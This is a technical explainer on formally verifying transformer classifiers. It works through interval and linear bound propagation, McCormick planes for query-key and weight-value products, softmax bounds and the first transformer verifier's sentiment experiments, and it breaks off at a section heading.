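# Verifying transformers: why attention products are hard to bound and what remains uncertified

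## What it means to verify a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by combining information from every position with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, and today's large language models descend from it. Verifying a transformer means proving mathematically that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so running the network on examples cannot prove that the property holds for all of it.

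Only some properties can be proved this way. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can mathematically define what it means to translate English into Hindi correctly. Full correctness therefore cannot be proved. People can, however, specify a condition on the input and a condition the output must meet whenever the input condition holds. For instance, a robot's controller should never choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. Researchers most often study robustness, which requires that a small change to the input leave the answer unchanged. A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition but whose output breaks the output condition.

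### The verification problem

A transformer can classify film reviews as positive or negative. It first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word as a point in space. After several layers, it computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the higher score. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first transformer verifier. The verifier allows the embeddings of one or two chosen words to move by a distance of at most ε and holds the other words fixed. The perturbation set contains every input this allows. Distance can mean the straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm), the largest change in any single coordinate (ℓ∞) or the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (ℓ1).

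The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its rival. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem:

δ(ε) = the smallest margin over all inputs in the perturbation set of size ε.

If δ(ε) is positive, no input in the set changes the label. With more than two classes, the same must hold against every rival.

A ball around an embedding is a convenient set but an imperfect model of how people change sentences. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the ℓ∞ ball in embedding space the standard threat model for transformer verification. By their calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest real token, so a proof at that size covers no word substitutions. One can instead define the set by synonyms. That set is finite but grows quickly with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with five options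 per word has about 95 trillion variants. Albarghouthi encloses each word's synonyms in an interval for every coordinate, which gives a continuous set containing all the variants and many other points.

Finding δ(ε) exactly is NP-hard even for a simple network, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Most verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on δ(ε), which is easier to compute. A positive bound proves that the property holds, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call it a false alarm when the bound is negative but the property holds.

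A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The lower bounds that take little compute are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers typically use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller regions, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes.

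The field's annual competition treats unsoundness as a much worse fault than failing to reach an answer. Under the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. Rounding can also undermine soundness. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point numbers, so the status of an input very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software that evaluates it.

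### Certificates and attacks

The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier proves the property. It is a lower bound on the true radius, which is the smallest distance at which the label changes. An attack searches for an input that flips the label, and if it finds one at distance ε, the true radius is at most ε. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses both proofs and violating inputs to narrow the range containing the true radius. Each proof raises the lower bound, and each violating input reduces the upper bound.

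When an attack fails to fool a network, that does not prove that no other allowed input would. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran a gradient-based attack on an image of a handwritten eight. The attack took 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points and could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified the worst image it found as an eight, but an exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

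For transformers, the gap between the two bounds can be moderate or very large, depending on the verifier. On a one-layer sentiment model, Shi and colleagues certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.454, while the nearest real word that flipped the label was 0.658 away on average. The true average radius lies between these values and may be well below 0.658, because points that correspond to no word can also flip the label.

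### Two ways to bound a network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how verifiers obtain their lower bounds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with clean values 2 and 1. Each may move by up to ε = 1, so x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2]. An affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant (zero here), computes

y = x₁ − 2x₂.

Next comes a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: h = max(0, y). The margin is

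m = x₁ − h + 1.5.

Here x₁ reaches the margin both directly and through the ReLU. Transformers have similar bypasses, called residual connections, around each sub-layer. At the clean input, y and h are both 0 and the margin is 3.5.

**Interval bound propagation** computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. When x₂ is between 0 and 2, the term −2x₂ is between −4 and 0. The upper bound of x₂ gives the lower bound of the term because a negative coefficient swaps the two bounds. Adding x₁, which is between 1 and 3, gives y between 1 − 4 = −3 and 3 − 0 = 3.

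Gowal and colleagues do the same with a centre and a radius. They pass the centre through the weights like an ordinary input (2 − 2 = 0) and the radius through the weights' absolute values (1 + 2 = 3), which gives the interval [−3, 3]. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends is enough to put h in [0, 3]. Since h enters the margin with a minus sign, the margin's lower bound uses h's upper bound, giving 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5. The proof fails because this bound is negative.

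No input in the set has a margin that low. For h to reach 3, x₁ must equal 3, but the calculation also set x₁ to 1. This happens because intervals do not record that both numbers come from the same input. Albarghouthi shows the problem in its simplest form with x − x. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

The method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but its error compounds with depth. When Shi and colleagues applied it as a baseline to transformers that classify sentiment, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.00027 with one layer, 0.00000038 with two and less than a billionth with three.

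**Linear bound propagation** recovers some of the lost relation by bounding each quantity with linear functions of earlier ones. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) set out the general method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN still needs a range from l to u for the input y of each ReLU, here l = −3 and u = 3. Over that range, the ReLU lies below the line joining its endpoints, u(y − l)/(u − l), which here is (y + 3)/2, and above any line ay with a slope a between 0 and 1.

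The margin contains −h, so a lower bound on the margin requires the upper line for h. This is the swap from before, applied to lines instead of numbers:

m ≥ x₁ − (y + 3)/2 + 1.5.

Substituting y = x₁ − 2x₂ carries the bound back to the input, and half of x₁ cancels:

m ≥ ½x₁ + x₂.

The last step is to turn this function into a number. Over a ball of radius ε, the minimum of a linear function is its value at the centre minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm is therefore the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for an ℓ∞ ball, the largest absolute value for an ℓ1 ball, and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball. The toy set is an ℓ∞ ball, so the bound is 2 − 1 × (½ + 1) = 0.5. This is positive, so the label is certified. For the smaller ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the same lines give 2 − √1.25, or about 0.88.

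To find the certified radius, a verifier repeats the calculation in a binary search over ε. It has to recompute the lines each time, because l and u change with ε. The toy network is simple enough to solve outright:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | 0.875 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | about 1.17 |
| Exact minimum | 1.5 | 1.75 |

An attacker who tried the input (2, −1), at distance 2, would find a margin of −0.5 and so prove that the true radius is at most 2.

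The slope of the lower line, a, can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This gave certified radii up to 26% larger than those from an earlier method that used the same slope for both lines. However, the rule is applied to each ReLU separately, and the line that fits best locally may not give the best final bound. In the toy network, the rule gives a = 1, which leads to an upper bound of 5.5 on the margin. Setting a = 0 would lower the bound to 4.5, the true maximum.

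In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes backwards through every layer, and it must first find l and u for all earlier layers. The computation still grows only polynomially. In 2018, the method handled a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It is still used in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

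### Inside one attention head

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, all following the steps Vaswani and colleagues defined.

The head first multiplies the vector at each position i by three fixed weight matrices. The results are a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j by taking their dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in a key, gives the attention score:

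sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.

A function called softmax turns the scores for one query into attention weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose a sentence has two words and every vector has a single coordinate. The first word's query is 1, the keys are 1 and 0, and the values are 2 and −1. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output for the first word is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1, or about 1.19.

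If the embedding of the first word now varies, its query, key and value all vary with it. The word's score with itself is then the product of a varying query and a varying key. Both weights change, including the weight on the second word, because they share a denominator. In the final sum, the first word's varying weight is multiplied by its varying value. These two multiplications, query times key and weight times value, are the attention products.

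Shi and colleagues use the name cross-nonlinearity for operations that multiply or divide two quantities that both depend on the perturbed input, including the division inside softmax. They also point out that the output at each position depends on the input at all positions. A change to a single word therefore affects every position after one attention layer, so every query, key and value varies in the next layer.

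The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, each with 64 coordinates. For a 32-word sentence, one layer performs about half a million multiplications of queries by keys and as many of attention weights by values.

The other main component of a layer, the feed-forward network, has no such step. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, adds a constant, applies a ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix. Both matrices are fixed after training, so they are the same for every input in the perturbation set. Like the −2 in the toy network, each weight has a known sign, so a verifier can choose the correct bound before it starts. In an attention score, the key is multiplied by a query instead of a fixed weight. If the query can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, its sign is not fixed, and neither end of the key's interval is the right choice for every value of the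 query.

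## Why a product of two uncertain quantities is hard to bound

Suppose one coordinate of a query, q, lies between −1 and 2, and the matching coordinate of a key, k, lies between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations, which gives −1, −3, 2 and 6. The smallest and largest of these bound the product, so it lies between −3 and 6. Checking the endpoints is enough because qk is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

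This range is exact if q and k vary independently, but it doesn't show how the product changes with q and k. To capture that, as linear bounds did for the ReLU, a verifier needs one linear function of q and k that stays below qk over the whole rectangle of possible values, and another that stays above it. These are called planar bounds because the graph of each function is a plane.

### The saddle

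The surface z = xy is a saddle, known in geometry as a hyperbolic paraboloid. It curves upwards along the line y = x, where its height is x², and downwards along y = −x, where its height is −x². It is straight along any line parallel to the x- or y-axis.

A calculation by Göß, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains*, makes this precise. Take two points on the surface and join them with a straight chord. If x changes by Δx and y by Δy between the points, then at a fraction r of the way along, the surface lies below the chord by

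r(1 − r)ΔxΔy.

The surface z = xy lies below its chord when x and y rise together, and above its chord when one rises while the other falls. A convex function never rises above its chords and a concave function never falls below them, so xy is neither.

Convex functions, such as the exponential in softmax, are easy to bound from below because a tangent never rises above the function. But a tangent plane to the saddle z = xy cuts through it. At the origin, the tangent plane is z = 0, and xy is positive in two of the surrounding quadrants and negative in the other two.

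Moving or tilting the plane does not remove the problem. Subtracting any plane ax + by + c from xy leaves

(x − b)(y − a) − (ab + c),

which is the same saddle in a new position. A plane that stays below the surface therefore cannot touch it at any point inside the rectangle, since it would have to be tangent there and would cut through. It can touch only at the boundary. Shi and colleagues show that the gap between the surface and a plane below it always takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking four corners is enough to establish that a planar bound is valid.

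### Four planes from four products

Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product:

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives xy − l_y x − l_x y + l_x l_y ≥ 0, and moving everything except xy to the other side gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The right-hand side contains no product of variables, so it is a plane, and it lies below the surface throughout the rectangle. The distances to the upper ends, u_x − x and u_y − y, are never negative either. Pairing each distance for x with each distance for y gives four planes in all, two below the surface and two above:

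| Product that is never negative | Resulting bound | With q in [−1, 2] and k in [1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) | xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y | qk ≥ q − k + 1 |
| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) | xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y | qk ≥ 3q + 2k − 6 |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) | xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y | qk ≤ q + 2k − 2 |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) | xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y | qk ≤ 3q − k + 3 |

The planes are named after McCormick, who published them in 1976. According to Göß and colleagues, they are now a standard part of global optimisation software.

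The gap between the surface and each plane is the product in the left-hand column. For q − k + 1, the gap is (q + 1)(k − 1), which is zero along the edges q = −1 and k = 1 of the rectangle and grows to 6 at the opposite corner, where q = 2 and k = 3. The other lower plane, 3q + 2k − 6, matches the surface along the other two edges.

Taking the higher of the two lower planes at each point gives a bound that equals xy on all four edges of the rectangle. This bound is the lower half of the McCormick envelope. The two planes meet along the diagonal from (l_x, u_y) to (u_x, l_y), which cuts the rectangle into two triangles. Over each triangle the envelope is a single plane that equals xy at the three corners. A convex function that does not exceed xy at those corners cannot exceed the plane anywhere in the triangle, so no convex lower bound is tighter. The upper half works in the same way, except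 that its planes meet along the other diagonal.

### How much each bound gives away

The size of the gap depends on the half-widths of the two intervals, ε_x = (u_x − l_x)/2 and ε_y = (u_y − l_y)/2. Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints, and measure position inside the rectangle by

σ = (x − m_x)/ε_x and τ = (y − m_y)/ε_y,

which both run from −1 to 1. With P = m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y for the plane tangent to the saddle at the centre, the product becomes

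xy = P + ε_xε_y στ.

The mean gap is the average over the rectangle, with every point counted equally.

The gap between xy and the plane built from the two lower ends is (x − l_x)(y − l_y) = ε_xε_y(1 + σ)(1 + τ). The factors 1 + σ and 1 + τ each average 1 over the rectangle, so the mean gap is ε_xε_y. No other plane that stays below xy has a smaller mean gap. The average of xy over the rectangle is m_x m_y, and the average of a plane is its height at the centre, which is halfway between its heights at the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). A plane that stays below xy can be no higher than l_x u_y and u_x l_y at those corners, so its average is at most m_x m_y − ε_xε_y.

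Both lower McCormick planes reach this optimum, and so does any weighted average of them. Their equal-weight average is P − ε_xε_y, the tangent plane at the centre lowered just enough to lie on or below the surface.

**A convex quadratic.** A curved bound can follow the saddle more closely. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, derived the convex quadratic lower bound with the smallest mean gap. In the notation above it is

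P + ε_xε_y[(σ + τ)²/2 − 1].

Subtracting this lower bound from xy leaves a gap of ε_xε_y(1 − σ²/2 − τ²/2). Since σ² and τ² each average ⅓, the mean gap is (2/3)ε_xε_y.

**The two-plane envelope.** The higher of the two McCormick planes is

P + ε_xε_y(|σ + τ| − 1),

so the gap is ε_xε_y(1 + στ − |σ + τ|). The term στ averages zero and |σ + τ| averages ⅔, which leaves (1/3)ε_xε_y.

| Lower bound | Mean gap | Largest gap | Mean gap in the example |
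|---|---|---|---|
| One McCormick plane | ε_xε_y | 4ε_xε_y | 1.5 |
| Equal mixture of both planes | ε_xε_y | 2ε_xε_y | 1.5 |
| Best convex quadratic | (2/3)ε_xε_y | ε_xε_y | 1.0 |
| Two-plane envelope | (1/3)ε_xε_y | ε_xε_y | 0.5 |

Every bound in the table has the same gap, ε_xε_y, at the centre of the rectangle, so the tighter bounds improve on the others only away from the centre. The centre is the midpoint of a diagonal along which the saddle bulges upwards, and a convex function cannot bulge upwards.

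As with the lines for a ReLU, the best local fit may not give the best final bound. Huang and colleagues point out that the result depends on the gap at the input with the smallest margin, not on the mean gap.

All these gaps scale with the area of the rectangle. Halving the width of both intervals divides the gaps by four, which is why small perturbation sets are much easier to verify. In a deep network, if loose bounds in one layer make the intervals for the next layer's queries and keys twice as wide as necessary, the gaps there are four times as large.

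### Why the envelope cannot simply be carried forward

The two-plane envelope has a third of the mean gap of a single plane, but linear bound propagation cannot use it everywhere. The method can substitute only linear functions, and the higher of two planes is not linear. Liu and colleagues note that propagating the envelope would mean handling an exponentially growing number of planes.

An attention score is a sum of d products. If each product has two lower planes, the lower bound on the sum is the highest of the 2ᵈ planes obtained by picking one plane per product and adding them. For a head with 64 coordinates, that is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, combinations for a single score. The weights computed from these scores then enter products with the values, where the number of combinations multiplies again.

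Optimisation software avoids writing out this list by introducing a new variable z for each product and keeping the four planes as separate constraints on x, y and z. *Extended formulations for convex hulls of graphs of bilinear functions* (2017) studies how extra variables like these allow a short description of a shape that might otherwise need a very large number of faces.

For attention, even the short description would need half a million new variables and about two million constraints to cover the query-key products in one layer of the base model for a 32-word sentence. The verifier would also have to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, whereas linear bound propagation only evaluates a formula. Transformer verifiers built on linear bounds therefore use only one plane above and one below each product, either fixed in advance or chosen to suit the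 property.

Bounds on attention scores are loose because of the curvature of the saddle, the number of products in each score, and the dependence between queries and keys.

### Errors add up across a head

Shi and colleagues bound a score by bounding each of its d products separately and adding the results. Every lower plane lies on or below its product, so the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel.

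Suppose every query and key coordinate in the head has the same half-width e. The mean gap is then e² for each product and de² for the sum over d coordinates. Attention divides the sum by √d, which reduces the mean gap to √d × e². For a head with 64 coordinates, the lower and upper bounds on a score are on average 8e² below and above the true value.

If all the coordinates varied independently, the d products would share no variables, and the sum of their separate envelopes would be the tightest convex bound on the whole sum. A tighter convex bound therefore requires information about how the coordinates vary together.

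### A query and a key from the same input

Queries and keys do move together, because the network computes both from the same input. The smallest example has one word with a single-coordinate embedding x between −1 and 1. Let the query and key matrices both be the number 1, so that

q = k = x.

The word's score with itself is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of q and k, both [−1, 1], so it returns [−1, 1] for the product. A score of −1 would require one of q and k to be 1 and the other −1, which is impossible because both equal the word's embedding, x.

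McCormick's planes do not repair the lower end. *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023) gives the form they take when both factors are the same variable. The two lower planes become the tangents to the parabola at the ends of the interval, and the upper planes merge into the chord between those ends. Here that means

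x² ≥ −2x − 1, x² ≥ 2x − 1 and x² ≤ 1.

At x = 0 both lower lines have height −1, so even the full envelope allows a score of −1.

In this example, the error in the lower bound comes entirely from treating q and k as unrelated, while the error in the upper bound comes from curvature. A verifier that used the fact that q = k could bound the square from below by its tangent at x = 0, which is the line z = 0, and obtain the correct minimum. The chord that bounds it from above has height 1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. No straight upper bound can be lower there, because it must have a height of at least 1 at both ends of the interval, so using q = k does not remove this error.

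The bound gets looser as coordinates are added. If the head has 64 coordinates, each with qₕ = kₕ = xₕ between −1 and 1, the true scaled score lies between 0 and 8, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −8 to 8. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so an error of 8 changes a term in its sum by a factor of almost 3,000.

In a trained network the query and key matrices differ, so q and k are seldom equal. The possible pairs (q, k) may still fill only a small part of the rectangle. Suppose both coordinates lie in [−1, 1] and never differ by more than 0.2. Because

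qk = [(q + k)² − (q − k)²]/4,

the product cannot fall below −0.2²/4 = −0.01, yet the rectangle alone allows −1.

Göß and colleagues give an algorithm for the tightest convex lower bound on xy when the possible pairs form a polygon, even if the polygon has notches. They tested polygons with horizontal and vertical edges on a library of general optimisation problems. The added constraints reduced the total number of subproblems a branch-and-bound solver examined, but solving times stayed about the same. The tests did not involve neural networks, and linear bound propagation could not use these bounds directly because they can contain quadratic and rational pieces.

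Dependence can also disappear between one product and another. Take two queries and two keys, each a single number in [−1, 1], and consider

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂.

Each of the four terms in q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 4, as does applying McCormick's planes to one product at a time. The true maximum is 2, because the sum equals q₁(k₁ + k₂) + q₂(k₁ − k₂), and k₁ + k₂ and k₁ − k₂ cannot both be large. Later layers mix information from several positions, so such sums can arise once a verifier replaces the intermediate steps with linear bounds.

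*Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) measures this loss as a ratio. The numerator is the gap between the upper and lower bounds found by bounding each term separately, and the denominator is the gap between the tightest convex and concave bounds on the whole sum. In the example, the ratio is 2 when all four variables are zero.

The same kind of loss occurs after the scores are computed. Many verifiers pass each score on as a separate interval, which discards how the scores relate to each other and to the values. In *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove how tight a bound on the softmax step can be when the verifier knows only those intervals. Any tighter bound requires information about how the scores vary with each other or with the values.

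### From one varying word to all of them

The number of products with two varying factors depends on the layer. When only one word may change, the queries, keys and values of all other words are constant in the first layer.

A 32-word sentence has 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores per head. In the first layer they divide as follows:

- 961 scores compare two unchanged words and do not vary at all.
- 62 scores compare the changed word with an unchanged one. One factor is fixed, so the score is a linear function of the other, and a verifier can bound it as it would an ordinary matrix multiplication.
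- One score compares the changed word with itself. Both factors vary, as in the running example.

The second attention product is already somewhat harder to bound in this layer. All 1,024 weights can vary because the weights for each query share a denominator, but only the changed word's value varies. Each of the 32 outputs therefore contains one weight-value pair in which both factors vary and 31 in which only the weight varies.

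From the second layer on, every position varies, so both the query and the key vary in all 1,024 scores in each head. With eight heads of 64 coordinates each, the number of query-key products that need planar bounds rises from 512 in the first layer to 524,288 in the second. The rectangles for these products are also wider than necessary, because the intervals for the new queries and keys include the errors from the first layer.

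## One fixed plane per product: the first transformer verifier

Before 2020, verifiers could usually handle only relatively simple architectures. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) lists the original CROWN implementation as covering only feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Shi and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to transformers by adding a fixed pair of planes for every product and a way to carry bounds through attention with less computation. Later papers often call their verifier CROWN-BaF, where "BaF" stands for "backward and forward". In 2026, Huang and colleagues still treated its planes as the state of the art for attention products.

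### The two planes

For a product xy with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, the verifier uses

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

These are two of the four McCormick planes. With the query coordinate q in [−1, 2] and the key coordinate k in [1, 3], they are q − k + 1 and 3q − k + 3.

The planes are optimal in that they have the smallest mean gap possible for a plane. But Shi and colleagues show in an appendix that the other two McCormick planes have the same mean gap, so neither pair is better by this criterion.

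The choice still matters. Subtracting the lower plane from the upper one leaves

(u_y − l_y)(x − l_x),

which in the example is 2(q + 1). The planes meet at q = −1, where they give the product exactly, and are 6 apart at q = 2. If the key took the role of x instead, the upper plane would be q + 2k − 2 and the distance would be 3(k − 1). The bounds would then be exact at k = 1 and loosest at k = 3. A fixed rule uses the same version for every property. Later verifiers tune the planes to the property, while Liu and colleagues replace them with bounds built from ReLUs.

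### From single products to a score

Adding the lower planes for all d products in an attention score and dividing by √d gives a lower bound on the score:

sᵢⱼ ≥ (1/√d) Σₘ (l_k qₘ + l_q kₘ − l_q l_k),

where l_q and l_k are the lower ends of the intervals for coordinate m of the query and key. Adding the upper planes gives the upper bound. Every coefficient is a known number, so both bounds are linear in the query and the key.

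Queries and keys are linear in the vectors entering the layer, so the verifier can rewrite them in terms of those vectors without further error. This gives a pair of linear functions of the vectors at positions i and j.

The planes are exact when only one factor varies. If y has the fixed value c, then l_y = u_y = c and both planes reduce to cx.

### Through softmax to the output

Softmax combines all the scores for one query, so the verifier needs linear bounds on a function of many variables. As Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *GaLileo*, the first verifier splits softmax into simple operations and bounds them in turn:

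1. **Exponential.** The exponential curves upwards, so a tangent bounds it from below and the chord across its range bounds it from above.
2. **Sum.** Adding the lower bounds on the exponentials gives a lower bound on the denominator, and adding the upper bounds gives an upper bound. This step has no gap of its own.
3. **Reciprocal.** For positive numbers, 1/z also curves upwards, so a tangent and a chord work again. Because 1/z falls as z rises, the lower bound on the denominator goes into the upper bound on the reciprocal, and vice versa.
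4. **Multiplication.** An attention weight is an exponential times the reciprocal of the denominator. Both factors vary, so the verifier applies its two planes.
5. **Weighted sum of values.** The verifier applies the planes once more to each weight and value, then adds the results over all positions.

The reciprocal step works only if the lower bound on the denominator is positive. A tangent to the exponential can be negative even though the exponential itself is always positive. If the lowest possible score is l, the tangent at p has height eᵖ(1 + l − p) at l, which is positive only when p < l + 1. For wide ranges, the verifier may therefore have to move the tangent point towards the lower end, which makes the bound looser at the upper end.

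The two-word head from the first section shows how the errors build up. The first word had a query and key of 1 and a value of 2, while the second had a key of 0 and a value of −1. Now let the first word's embedding move by t, with t between −0.2 and 0.2, so that

q = 1 + t, k = 1 + t and v = 2 + t.

The second word stays fixed. The first word's score with itself is (1 + t)², and the planes give

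0.96 + 1.6t ≤ s ≤ 1.04 + 2t.

The remaining steps, with each tangent taken at the middle of its range, give these results:

| Quantity | True range | Interval bounds | Range from linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| Exponential of the score | 1.90 to 4.22 | 1.90 to 4.22 | 1.70 to 4.22 |
| Denominator | 2.90 to 5.22 | 2.90 to 5.22 | 2.70 to 5.22 |
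| Reciprocal | 0.19 to 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Weight on the first word | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.36 to 1.46 | 0.54 to 1.35 |
| Output | 0.83 to 1.59 | 0.31 to 3.01 | 0.61 to 2.79 |

The intervals are exact up to and including the reciprocal, while the linear bounds are already slightly loose by then. At the weight, the linear bounds become tighter than the intervals. Interval arithmetic pairs the largest exponential with the smallest denominator, even though a large exponential also makes the denominator large. The linear bounds express both as functions of t, so they keep part of this dependence.

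The bounds allow an attention weight of 1.35, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The verifier splits softmax into separate operations, and none of the resulting bounds requires the weights for a query to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 work on interpretability uses a forward version of the verifier as a baseline, call this a structural limitation. It matters most for the properties they study, which concern the attention weights themselves, such as which words receive the most attention.

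The choice between the tied planes also changes the bounds in this example. The figures above treat the exponential as x and the reciprocal as y in the multiplication step. Swapping them selects the other upper plane, which has the same mean gap but lowers the upper bound on the weight from 1.35 to 1.16 and the upper bound on the output from 2.79 to 2.08.

### Backward and forward passes

Linear bound propagation, as described for the toy network, works backwards from the quantity being bounded to the input. A forward pass instead starts at the input and bounds each quantity with linear functions of the input as soon as it reaches that quantity. The two-word example worked this way, since every bound was a function of t.

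A backward pass takes about as much computation as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, but the verifier needs one for every quantity it bounds. These quantities include every query, key, exponential and denominator, because the verifier needs their ranges before it can place the planes or choose the tangents.

Because attention mixes positions, each of these passes involves every position in the sentence. To bound the vectors at all n positions, the verifier must store n² blocks of coefficients, one for each pair of a position in the later layer and a position in the earlier layer. With 32 words and vectors of 256 coordinates, that is 1,024 blocks of 65,536 coefficients, or about 67 million coefficients, for the lower bounds alone.

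If only one word can change, only one embedding varies, so a forward pass stores one block for each position, describing how the vector there depends on that embedding. This reduces the number of blocks from n² to n and the number of coefficients in the example to about 2 million. If two words may change, there are 2n blocks, and if every word may change, there are n² again.

A forward pass replaces a quantity with its bounds without accounting for how later layers will use it, so it can miss cancellations. In the toy network, h = max(0, y) with y = x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ lies in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2]. Suppose the next layer computes h + x₂ and h, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is then x₂, which is never below 0.

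A backward pass substitutes the definitions of the two quantities, h cancels, and the bound is exactly 0. A forward pass has already replaced h with its lower line, y, in the first quantity and with its upper line, (y + 3)/2, in the second. Subtracting gives

x₁/2 − 1.5,

whose minimum is −1. Interval arithmetic gives −3. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* works through another small network with the same ranking. There, the backward bounds remain the tightest even when the backward pass takes its intermediate ranges from the forward pass.

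The verifier of Shi and colleagues combines the two passes. It uses the forward pass for the operations inside attention, where positions mix, and the backward pass for affine layers and functions of one variable such as ReLU. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so a backward pass through it needs only n blocks. This pass can stop at the output of attention, which the forward pass has already bounded by linear functions of the input. The combination preserves cancellations within the feed-forward network but can lose those inside attention.

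In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' timing comparison, the combined method took about 25 seconds, while a fully backward pass took 140 to 180 seconds. They say the combination balances tightness and speed better than either direction alone.

### The experiment

Shi and colleagues tested the verifier on two sentiment datasets, Yelp (customer reviews) and SST (sentences from film reviews). They trained classifiers with one, two and three layers. Each layer had four attention heads, vectors of 256 coordinates and a feed-forward network with 512 hidden units. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors between sub-layers, and they removed its division by the standard deviation because that division made the bounds much looser.

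The evaluation used ten correctly classified test sentences from each dataset and perturbed one word's embedding in each sentence. It compared the certified radius with the radius from interval bounds and with the distance to the nearest real word that changed the label. That distance is an upper bound on the true radius.

The average ℓ2 radii on Yelp were:

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
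|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | about 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | about 1 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | about 1 |

With one layer, the linear bounds certified a radius about 1,600 times larger than interval bounds did. With three layers, the ratio was about 100 million, because the two extra layers shrank the radius from interval bounds by a factor of more than 400,000 and the radius from linear bounds by a factor of less than 7.

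The certified radii also differ from word to word, and Shi and colleagues found that they consistently reflected how important each word was to the sentiment. If the proof fails after a small movement of one word's embedding, the classifier probably relies heavily on that word. But a loose bound can also make the radius small, so a small radius alone does not establish that a word matters.

### Repeating the experiment

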